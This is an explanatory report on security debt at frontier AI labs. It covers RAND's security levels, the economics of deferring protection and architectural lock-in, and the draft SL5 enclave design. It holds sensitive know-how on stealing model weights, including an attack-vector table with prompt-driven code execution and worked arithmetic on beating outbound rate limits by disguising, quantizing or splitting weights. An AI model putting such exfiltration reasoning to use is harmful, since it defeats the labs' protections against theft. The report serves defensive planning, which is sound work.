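# Security debt and the difficulty of retrofitting strong protection onto running AI infrastructure

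## What security debt is and what AI labs are being asked to reach

Security debt is protective work that an organization has put off and must later do on systems already in use. Risk and extra cost build up in the meantime. Any firm that runs software can have security debt, but it matters especially for frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability. Many of these labs grew quickly with the ordinary defenses of a startup, and security specialists now want them to withstand thieves who work for a capable state. This requires retrofitting, which means adding protection to networks, buildings and a workforce that are already operating.

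The debt metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham, a programmer whose team built software for managing portfolios of short-term securities. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. He wrote that a little debt speeds development so long as the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough of it can bring an engineering organization to a standstill. He thought the borrowing was worthwhile, and compared the alternative, working out the whole program before writing any of it, to paying in full up front.

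Later writers separated principal from interest. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (Ahmadjee, Mera-Gómez and Bahsoon, 2021) treats the principal as the value of the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest as the additional effort that repayment comes to require. In security, the principal is the deferred protective work, and the interest is the extra work and exposure until someone does it. Suppose a company lets all its engineers reach its servers with one shared password. The principal is the work of giving each engineer a separate account. The interest includes rewriting the scripts that engineers build around the shared password in the meantime, and the risk that a thief finds the password first.

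Security debt differs from financial debt in ways that matter for AI labs. A lender collects on a schedule and cannot collect more than the borrower owes, but an attacker can exploit all the weaknesses at once, at any time, and the loss can exceed what the skipped repairs would have cost. Much security debt is also never recorded. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) searched open-source projects and gathered 201 cases of security shortcuts that developers had admitted in code comments, change descriptions, issue reports and proposed changes. Such a count is only a minimum, because it leaves out shortcuts that nobody noticed or wrote down. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) points out that security debt can also be unintentional, and debt that stays invisible can accumulate into a serious risk.

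Even the principal of a security debt is hard to determine, because it is the gap between current security and an ideal that depends on the attacker. A company with almost no debt when the attackers are petty criminals may have an enormous one when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

### Why a stolen model cannot be recalled

Most of the concern about labs centers on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able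 to infer it from the weights.

A company can change a stolen password, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen model weights. When a developer publishes a model, hosting sites can take it down, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A stolen copy poses the same problem. The thief can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't correct it or cut off its users.

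RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented case of confirmed model theft as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of the major state operations they know of.

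### Five levels and 38 ways in

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier labs, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
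|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying weights harder; two independent layers of security |
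| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate at which data leaves; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Confidential computing is hardware protection that hides data and code from the host machine and its operators while they are in use. At SL5, protected systems are isolated by an air gap, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. The upper levels also require high assurance, which is protection backed by evidence strong enough to rely on against expert attackers, and a clean scan for known flaws does not provide that evidence.

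To decide which defense belongs at which level, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), generally assuming the target was an average technology company at SL1. The researchers placed defenses against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the result through further rounds of consultation.

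| Category of attack | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw for which a patch already exists |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in an authentication product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the data |
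| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the system execute code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading the signals that equipment leaks |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device in an office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the lab builds in |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

Many of the categories on this list are independent routes to the same weights, so heavy spending on one does not make up for neglect of another. RAND gives the example of a lab whose security is comprehensive except for one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights. Eight of the vectors are probably feasible for states but not for amateurs, criminals or insiders. A firm that had planned only for criminals would have had little reason to record missing defenses against those eight as debt.

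RAND offered the benchmarks as a calibration aid. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 and SL5 rows therefore rest on contested judgment, though the experts strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary products did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of requirements for that level. It concentrates on long-lead items, which an organization must order or begin years before it needs them.

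The security level a lab is asked to reach depends on what its models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's published policy, which sets SL2 for models that would give certain help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. For models that automate machine-learning research, the policy recommends SL4, provided the whole field adopts it. The policy adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures, which leaves the company considerable room to decide when it has met those goals. Thiergart and colleagues consider a more advanced stage, when a lab is approaching fully automated AI research. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

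### Three kinds of debt

Measured against targets like these, a lab's security debt consists of known flaws, missing controls, and designs that cannot support a required control. Each type takes different work to fix.

A known flaw is a defect that someone has identified but that has not been fixed on a running system. The breach of the password-manager company LastPass, one of RAND's examples, started with a vulnerability in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. Repaying this kind of debt means installing an update, and the hard part is knowing which machines need it, including machines the company does not own.

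A missing control is a protection that the existing system could support but nobody has put in place. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back. From SL2 upward, RAND's benchmark confines weights to servers. A lab can impose that rule on its existing computers by moving the files, blocking local copies and logging access, but it also has to find another way of working for everyone who relied on a local copy.

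In the remaining cases, the system has no place to add the protection. One example is accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that can deny the host computer access to their memory even when an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead depends on a protected area within the host's main processor. Hardware security features take years to develop, and a buyer who wants them has to work with the chip vendor before the design is final. Cunningham's remedy for debt was to rewrite promptly, but a lab that buys its chips does not control their design.

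Design problems are common in ordinary software too. Ahmadjee and colleagues cite earlier work that traces about half of security issues to design, and describe these as the most harmful and the hardest to identify. They study smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which are an extreme case because they cannot change after release. Developers must deploy a repaired version while the faulty one stays in place. In less rigid systems, a team may learn which category a debt belongs to only when it tries to add a missing control and discovers that the architecture cannot support it.

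### Where the labs stand

Outsiders have to estimate how far labs have come. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit effort behind the draft standard, estimated that most frontier labs were "just finishing SL2" and moving solidly toward SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and that some labs were much lower. Her view is informed by her work, which brings her into contact with lab security staff, but she called it her own estimate and said that nobody had stated such levels publicly.

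A newer estimate is somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, describes the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. It also credits Anthropic with controls nearer to SL4, including an allowlist that lets only approved programs run and a limit on how much data can leave the network. However, Anthropic enforces that limit at the network level, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The essay does not explain its SL3 estimate for the industry, which seems at odds with its complaint that a run of lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 revealed a low baseline.

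Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from 2024, gave a much harsher estimate, claiming that labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run tools that other people wrote. The three estimates come from different observers with no common test, and the 2024 claim was polemical, so together they don't establish that labs rose from the bottom of the scale to the middle in two years. Some improvement is plausible, but its size is unknown.

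Broader assessments do not assign labs a security level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, while others have made no public commitment. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They concluded in July 2026 that the AI ecosystem, including private labs, had yet to adopt systematic and sustainable security practices, and that state threats exceed what any single company can handle. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular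 co-wrote the paper and also worked on RAND's 2024 study, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation. Neither these assessments nor the individual estimates credit any lab with fully reaching SL4, let alone SL5.

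## Why fast-growing firms put off security spending

A startup has to split its money and engineers between security and everything else that might keep the company alive. Managers can have a sound reason to put security off, since waiting can be cheaper for the firm even when the same work will cost several times more later. But this depends on conditions that a successful firm outgrows, and the calculation leaves out losses to anyone outside the firm.

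### A bill that may never arrive

Take an invented startup that can build strong access controls into its systems now for $10 million, or add them in three years for $40 million. It has a 50% chance of surviving that long. Its discount rate is 30% a year, meaning that a dollar it keeps today could become $1.30 in a year if it went into growth instead. The later bill is then worth, in today's money,

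$40M × 0.5 ÷ 1.3³ ≈ $9.1M.

The later security bill is worth about $18.2 million today, but the firm has a 50% chance of failing before it comes due, in which case nobody pays. The expected cost of waiting is therefore about $9.1 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of acting now, so the firm waits. Paying now becomes cheaper once the firm's chance of survival exceeds about 55%.

By the same arithmetic, a firm with a 50% chance of survival gains by waiting until the later work costs about 4.4 times as much as the early work. Once survival is certain, the limit drops to about 2.2 times. A company that has just secured its future should therefore be much less willing to defer security work, but by then it may already have put off years of it.

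Investors often apply high discount rates to startups because so many of them fail. If the 30% discount rate already allows for that risk, halving the bill counts it twice, and the right figure is $18.2 million.

The example also leaves out the risk of theft. Waiting comes out ahead by only $0.9 million, so a modest risk of a breach can reverse the decision. Suppose that, at the end of the first year, there is a 5% chance of a breach that the early work would have prevented.

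| Case | Cost of waiting, in today's money | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% survival, no breach risk | $9.1M | Wait |
| Certain survival, no breach risk | $18.2M | Act now |
| 50% survival, breach would cost the firm $10M | $9.5M | Wait |
| 50% survival, breach would cost the firm $30M | $10.3M | Act now |

This table includes only the firm's own losses. If the breach cost the firm $10 million and everyone else $10 billion, the third row would not change. The owners of a limited company also cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a young firm has little of its own at stake in a very large disaster.

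### Does late work really cost many times more?

The fourfold price rise is an assumption. Many software engineers would call it conservative because they believe a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. That belief comes largely from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Boehm's curve for large projects showed the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software reached its users, while his curve for small projects was flatter.

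In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. They traced nearly every citation they found to Boehm's book or his related work. They identified only nine sources based on real project data, and the original data were often no longer available. They also examined a later table that presented nine references as studies of error costs. Only Boehm's used project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

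They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. They grouped defects by the project phase in which they arose and compared how long a fix took in each later phase. For coding mistakes, the median fix took 10 minutes at code review and 13 minutes in system testing. For requirements mistakes, it took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing, but individual times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only increase that passed their statistical tests was for planning mistakes, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

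This is good evidence against a universal law, but it is much less relevant to retrofitting a lab. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. All the teams used a disciplined method developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The records stop before delivery, whereas security debt concerns systems already in use. Fixing a defect in ten minutes is also very different from changing how every program in a company proves its identity.

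There is little evidence for or against the claim that architectural changes become much more expensive when delayed. Menzies and colleagues describe an earlier study of a million-line missile defense system, in which design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Costs rose only slowly as that project went on. Boehm credited a process that had removed architectural risk early, so the case gives little reason to expect the same result at a firm that skipped that work. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported much steeper increases, with defects in large projects costing 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not provide the raw data.

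These multiples lead to opposite decisions. If late work costs 1.3 times as much, as with the coding mistakes, the invented startup should wait even if it is certain to survive. If late work costs 100 times as much, it should wait only if its chance of survival is below about 2%. A lab can't rely on a rule of thumb, because the answer probably differs between kinds of debt. A missing software update may cost about the same to install next year. A network built around unrestricted access gets more expensive to fix, since every new tool that relies on that access adds to the work.

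A lab would need to know how much security work it has put off. In *Securing the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the security vendor Claroty, Stifel lists the extent of legacy technical debt among the "known unknowns". She also blames the slow preparation for advanced AI on the lack of meaningful incentives to build security in from the start.

### The value of shipping first

Security work takes time as well as money. Suppose building the access controls now would also delay the startup's product by two months, at a cost of $5 million a month. Building them early would then cost $20 million in total, and waiting would be cheaper even for a firm that is certain to survive.

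In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. In many information markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early brings a large reward. Anderson thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational under these conditions.

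He also argued that a platform's owner needs outside developers to write applications, and that mandatory security makes their work harder. He gave this as the reason Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which often made the controls irrelevant.

How far this applies to frontier labs depends on how much they gain from being first. If a business customer can switch models by changing a few lines of code, lock-in is weak and labs have less reason to rush. The argument about developers may fit better. A lab's researchers are in a similar position to Anderson's application writers because controls on model weights slow their experiments, so a lab competing for scarce researchers has a reason to keep those controls light.

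### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model for deciding how much to spend on security. It covers a single period, so it leaves out both discounting and the advantage of being first to market.

In the model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm spends an amount z, which lowers that probability to S(z, v). L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all. If an attack is certain, L is simply the loss. The firm chooses z to minimize its total expected cost:

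z + S(z, v)L.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more security spending always lowers the probability of a breach, but by less with each dollar and never to zero. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

For a worked example, let S = v/(z + 1), with z in millions of dollars. The firm minimizes z + vL/(z + 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (z + 1)² = vL, so the best choice is

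z = √(vL) − 1.

Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of a breach (v = 0.5) that would cost it $100 million (L). It should spend about $6.1 million on security, which cuts the probability of a breach to about 7%. Spending another million would reduce its expected losses by less than a million, so the firm is right to stop there.

Now suppose the same breach would cost society $10 billion. The formula then gives optimal spending of about $69.7 million, which would cut the probability of a breach to about 0.7%. If the firm stops at $6.1 million, society's expected loss is about $707 million. Spending the additional $63.6 million would reduce that loss by about $636 million, but it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $6.4 million, too little to justify the expense on financial grounds.

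These figures illustrate a gap between private and public interests and are not an estimate for any real lab. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. The model counts a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million, but most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. A firm should therefore never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the investment. In the example above, the best spending was 12% of that loss for the firm and 1.4% for society.

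They proved the limit for two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α greater than 0 and β at least 1, and S = v^(αz + 1), with α greater than 0. The first family includes the function in the worked example. α measures how productive the spending is in both families, and β also does so in the first. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to a much larger class of functions. The limit holds whenever S is log-convex in z, which means that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

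Outside that class, the 37% limit can fail. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), used the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is a sum that removes the risk completely. As k falls toward 2, the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Willemson showed that the function's tail can be adjusted to meet all the original conditions and still break the limit. When he dropped one condition, that the second derivative be continuous, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. Hausken had already published counterexamples, but his functions departed further from the original assumptions.

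The exceptions matter for labs because protection against states tends to require large projects, such as a shielded building or an isolated network, that give little protection until they are finished. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can add security in small amounts and faces no new fixed costs. They note that a fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend, and that if the fixed cost is large enough, the firm should not invest at all. So 37% is neither a safe ceiling nor a target for a lab's security budget, since the best share can be higher or far lower.

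In their second family of functions, when information is extremely vulnerable, the first dollars of protection reduce the risk so little that the best choice can be to spend nothing. In one example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the probability of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. A firm already in security debt could therefore neglect security until repairing it no longer seemed worth the money. A larger potential loss shrinks the range in which spending nothing is best, so a company with something very valuable to steal has less excuse for neglect.

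Nobody has measured how S, the probability of a breach, changes with security spending for a lab facing a foreign intelligence service. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of the original families of functions for S matched any real decline in vulnerability. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to continuous time, with attacks that arrive in clusters, but its users must still supply the effect of spending.

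Anderson gives a reason to expect slow progress from a common kind of security spending, the search for individual bugs. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours of testing is still unlikely to have found that particular bug. Anderson puts the chance at 10%, though the rates he states imply about 1%. His possible solutions include a single fix that removes a whole group of bugs, or a security-critical core small enough to check thoroughly. But he expected platform companies to resist a minimal core because it would make applications harder to write.

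### When somebody else bears the loss

The difference between $6.1 million and $69.7 million in the worked example comes entirely from losses that fall on other people. Anderson gave cash machine fraud as a real case of misplaced liability. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. Liability led American banks to use their security budgets more effectively, so they had much less fraud even though they spent less.

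The US Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may underinvest in security because some of the costs of cyberattacks fall on outsiders, and that this can be rational for the firms.

How much a lab loses when its model weights are stolen depends on who steals them. A competitor could do serious damage by using the stolen model to undercut the lab's prices, which gives labs a strong commercial reason to guard models that cost a great deal to train. But an intelligence service might use the model only in secret. The lab would keep its own copy and its customers, and might never learn of the theft. Its own loss could then be small in the case that worries governments most.

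Customers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how good a lab's security is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers at first offer $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Security has a similar problem when buyers can't distinguish strong protection from persuasive marketing. Outside evaluation should help, but Anderson observed that a seller who pays for the evaluation has a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator.

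In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper last updated in 2024, firms protect both themselves and their clients, but clients cannot observe what the firms spend, so the firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by moving the cost of attacks from clients to firms. The two remedies work equally well in the model, but probably would not for a frontier lab, because a young company cannot pay for a $10 billion loss even if it is legally liable. A minimum standard applies before the loss and does not depend on the firm's ability to pay afterward.

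The public could also pay for some of the protection. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". The experts they consulted ranked public-private partnerships on AI security sixth in importance among the paper's priorities. Joint funding might make sense, for example, for tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, which ranked eighth. A lab that developed such a device alone would bear the whole cost, while its competitors and the public would share the benefit.

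Several authors have ties to the security firm Irregular, and their disclosure statement lists public-private partnerships for security investment among the recommendations that match the firm's services. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from the recommendations on agents. RAND told the paper's peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The economic argument doesn't depend on who wrote the paper, since it applies whenever outsiders would bear a large loss. The conflict of interest matters more when judging how much public money top-level protection needs.

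### What outside pressure can change

Other industries have faced the same gap between private and public losses. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in sectors including nuclear, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies or industry consortia created these systems because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. All seven try to change the firm's calculation with penalties or benefits, which in the worked example would mean making $6.1 million an expensive choice.

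The researchers found that success depended on four elements:

- An institution with enough authority, money and expertise to run the system.
- Clear security requirements.
- Checks on compliance, such as audits and mandatory reports.
- Means of enforcement, such as fines or the loss of benefits already granted.

Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more common. This is evidence that compulsion can get firms to adopt measures they would otherwise skip. It is weaker evidence that compulsion would stop a capable state, because a firm can meet every requirement of a standard and still be breached by an attacker the standard was not designed to stop.

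Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI developers. The ratings are their own judgments about systems that they sketched for the purpose.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for developers of high-risk models | High, including defense against states | High | Heavy |
| Government authorization of developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
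| Voluntary certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The approach that demands the most of companies is also expected to achieve the most, but it is recommended only conditionally, depending on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become. Overly strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

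They also advise proportionality, which means matching requirements to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. This is sensible for most small companies but creates a problem for those that grow very quickly. A startup could face light requirements while it sets up its networks and habits, then cross a threshold and face heavy ones. It could legally put off security work when that work was cheapest, and would then be required to retrofit.

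## Why existing networks and code resist stronger isolation

By the time a startup adds the access controls it skipped, its engineers may have written years of software that works only because the controls are missing. This is an example of architectural lock-in, in which an early design decision becomes hard to reverse because people have built so much on it. Lock-in is especially likely to hinder isolation, because isolating a system means cutting connections that somebody may be using.

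### How a research cluster comes to depend on openness

A hypothetical lab has 30 researchers and one cluster, a group of linked computers that share the work of training a model. The engineers who set up the cluster assume that any person or program inside the network is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for 30 people who know each other, and it saves the engineers a lot of work.

AI labs keep datasets and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, on shared storage that every machine can read. A package mirror holds local copies of outside software and fetches new versions from the internet. Researchers work in notebooks, where they type a few lines of code, run them and see the result at once. An experiment tracker collects results, a job scheduler assigns tasks to machines, and all of a lab's code sits in one large repository.

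Soon these tools depend on one another. The tracker reads checkpoints from shared storage to draw its graphs. The scheduler's account can open every folder because it has to start everybody's jobs. A nightly test installs whatever the mirror fetched that day. None of this requires permission, so nobody writes it down. If 200 services share an open network, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible one-way connections, and the lab has no list of the ones it needs. Engineers could record the traffic for a month, but they would miss a script that runs once a quarter or a recovery tool that runs only after a failure.

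Years later, the lab has 2,000 employees and puts a network boundary around the machines that hold weights. The graphs stop updating, evaluation jobs fail, and a costly training run halts because it can't write to its log. Tracing every fault would hold up research, so the security team grants exceptions that let the old traffic through.

Each exception may be sensible by itself, but together they can open a path for stealing the weights. Suppose one exception lets training jobs send results to the tracker, and another lets the tracker send graphs to office laptops. A thief who controls a training job can disguise pieces of the weights as results and collect them from a laptop. If the lab grants 100 exceptions and each has an independent 1% chance of giving a thief a usable route, the chance of at least one such route is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Engineers then build new tools that rely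 on the exceptions, which makes the exceptions hard to withdraw too.

### One engineer's view of OpenAI's code

Outsiders rarely see how a frontier lab's software fits together, but *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) describes it first-hand. French-Owen, an engineer, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and published the account in July 2025, shortly after leaving. While he was there, the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and after about a year he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues. In a company growing that fast, few people can remember why an old connection between systems exists.

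He described one giant repository, mostly in Python, that held both libraries by veteran Google engineers and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. No central committee planned the architecture. The team that planned to do the work usually made the decision, and he saw about half a dozen libraries for the same task, such as managing queues. If OpenAI wanted every queued job to prove its identity, engineers might have to make the same change in each library and then persuade every team to adopt it.

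Testing such a change would also have been slow. French-Owen called the main server program "a bit of a dumping ground". Deploying it took several hours, some tests took about 30 minutes, and the automated checks on the shared code broke more often than he expected. He also described a case of lock-in unrelated to security. So much of the code assumed that work came in the form of chat messages and conversations that it was risky for engineers to ignore this structure, although his own team partly departed from it in building the coding agent Codex.

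French-Owen's account shows that rapid growth, duplicated code and the lack of anyone responsible for keeping the whole design consistent had created the conditions for lock-in at OpenAI, a leading lab. Restricting who may read the repository would not remove the dependencies inside it. His account does not show that OpenAI's weights were poorly protected, because he worked on products and was not describing how the company guarded them. He also reported efforts to improve the tools and consolidate how systems checked identity.

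### The network that the draft SL5 standard describes

Thiergart and colleagues propose an SL5 network that is almost the opposite of the open cluster. An air gap separates it from all outside networks, although it can join several sites and offices through encrypted links. The network contains weight enclaves, which are separately guarded areas with stricter rules for people, code and data. Any system that needs direct access to protected weights must run in an enclave. This includes systems for training, fine-tuning, running the finished model, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

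An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which lets a machine verify that the lab approved that exact code. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models can try out code that has not been through full human review, but experiments written by the models must run in confined machines with few privileges.

Applied to the invented cluster, these rules would change every tool that the researchers use.

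| Tool | In the open cluster | Under the draft SL5 design |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Every machine can read checkpoints | Protected weights stay inside enclaves |
| Package mirror | Fetches new software from the internet | Outside software waits in a separate staging area for screening |
| Notebooks | Researchers load weights and examine them line by line | Enclaves exclude all interactive coding |
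| Experiment tracker | Reads logs and checkpoints directly | Receives small results across the enclave boundary |
| Job scheduler | Starts any program on any machine | Starts only signed programs inside enclaves |
| Code repository | A researcher can run a change at once | A change needs testing and a signature before it enters an enclave |

Losing notebooks would hurt interpretability researchers most. They often look at one part of a model, form a guess and immediately check another part. In an enclave, each new line of code would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Engineers could prepare a set of approved tools that accept different settings, but a tool flexible enough to run any instruction would bring back the unrestricted coding that the rule forbids.

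Python makes signing harder because a program can load other files while it runs, so a signature on the main file proves little about the rest. The lab would have to identify every library and script that a job uses, freeze the whole set and sign it together. For an old, undocumented job, the lab would first have to find all the hidden dependencies.

An air gap makes it harder for malicious code to receive instructions or send data out, but the lab's own staff may still carry that code inside. Thiergart and colleagues require the lab to screen everything AI models could take in, including code, images and training data, before it leaves the staging area. They concede that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

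### A physical limit on data leaving

The draft therefore adds hardware at the enclave's boundary that limits how much data can leave each second, a safeguard meant to work even if an attacker gets in unnoticed. The time needed to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. For a hypothetical model whose weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, the limit would greatly lengthen that time.

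| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 3,100 tokens of text per second, enough for about 60 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A lab that runs thousands of agents would have to raise the limit or send out less. The draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only broad plans for experiments, which less capable models would carry out elsewhere. Research data can be far larger than text. At that rate, a 10-gigabyte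 recording of a model's internal activity would take more than nine days to leave.

A thief could also shorten the 2.5 years. Storing each weight with a quarter as many bits would cut the time to about seven and a half months, though it usually lowers a model's quality somewhat. If ten enclaves held copies of the same model, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in about three months. But a thief who used the whole connection would crowd out normal traffic and probably attract attention. Using only a tenth of a single connection, the theft would take 25 years.

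Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the exact limit. The attacker they consider is prepared to spend years on an operation, so 2.5 years may not be long enough by itself, though the stolen model would be old by the time the last piece arrived.

### Why the limit obstructs training across several sites

Training at several sites requires moving the kind of data that the limit is meant to hold back. In a common arrangement, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites share their proposed adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and apply the average. There is one gradient for every weight, so each exchange for the 1-terabyte model can also be about 1 terabyte.

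At 100 kilobits per second, one exchange of gradients between sites would take 2.5 years, and a large training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges. Even to exchange gradients once a day, the sites would have to shrink them by a factor of more than 900, because only about 1 gigabyte can leave in a day. The lab could raise the limit for training traffic, but a connection fast enough to send gradients is also fast enough to send weights, and a simple speed limiter cannot allow one while blocking the other.

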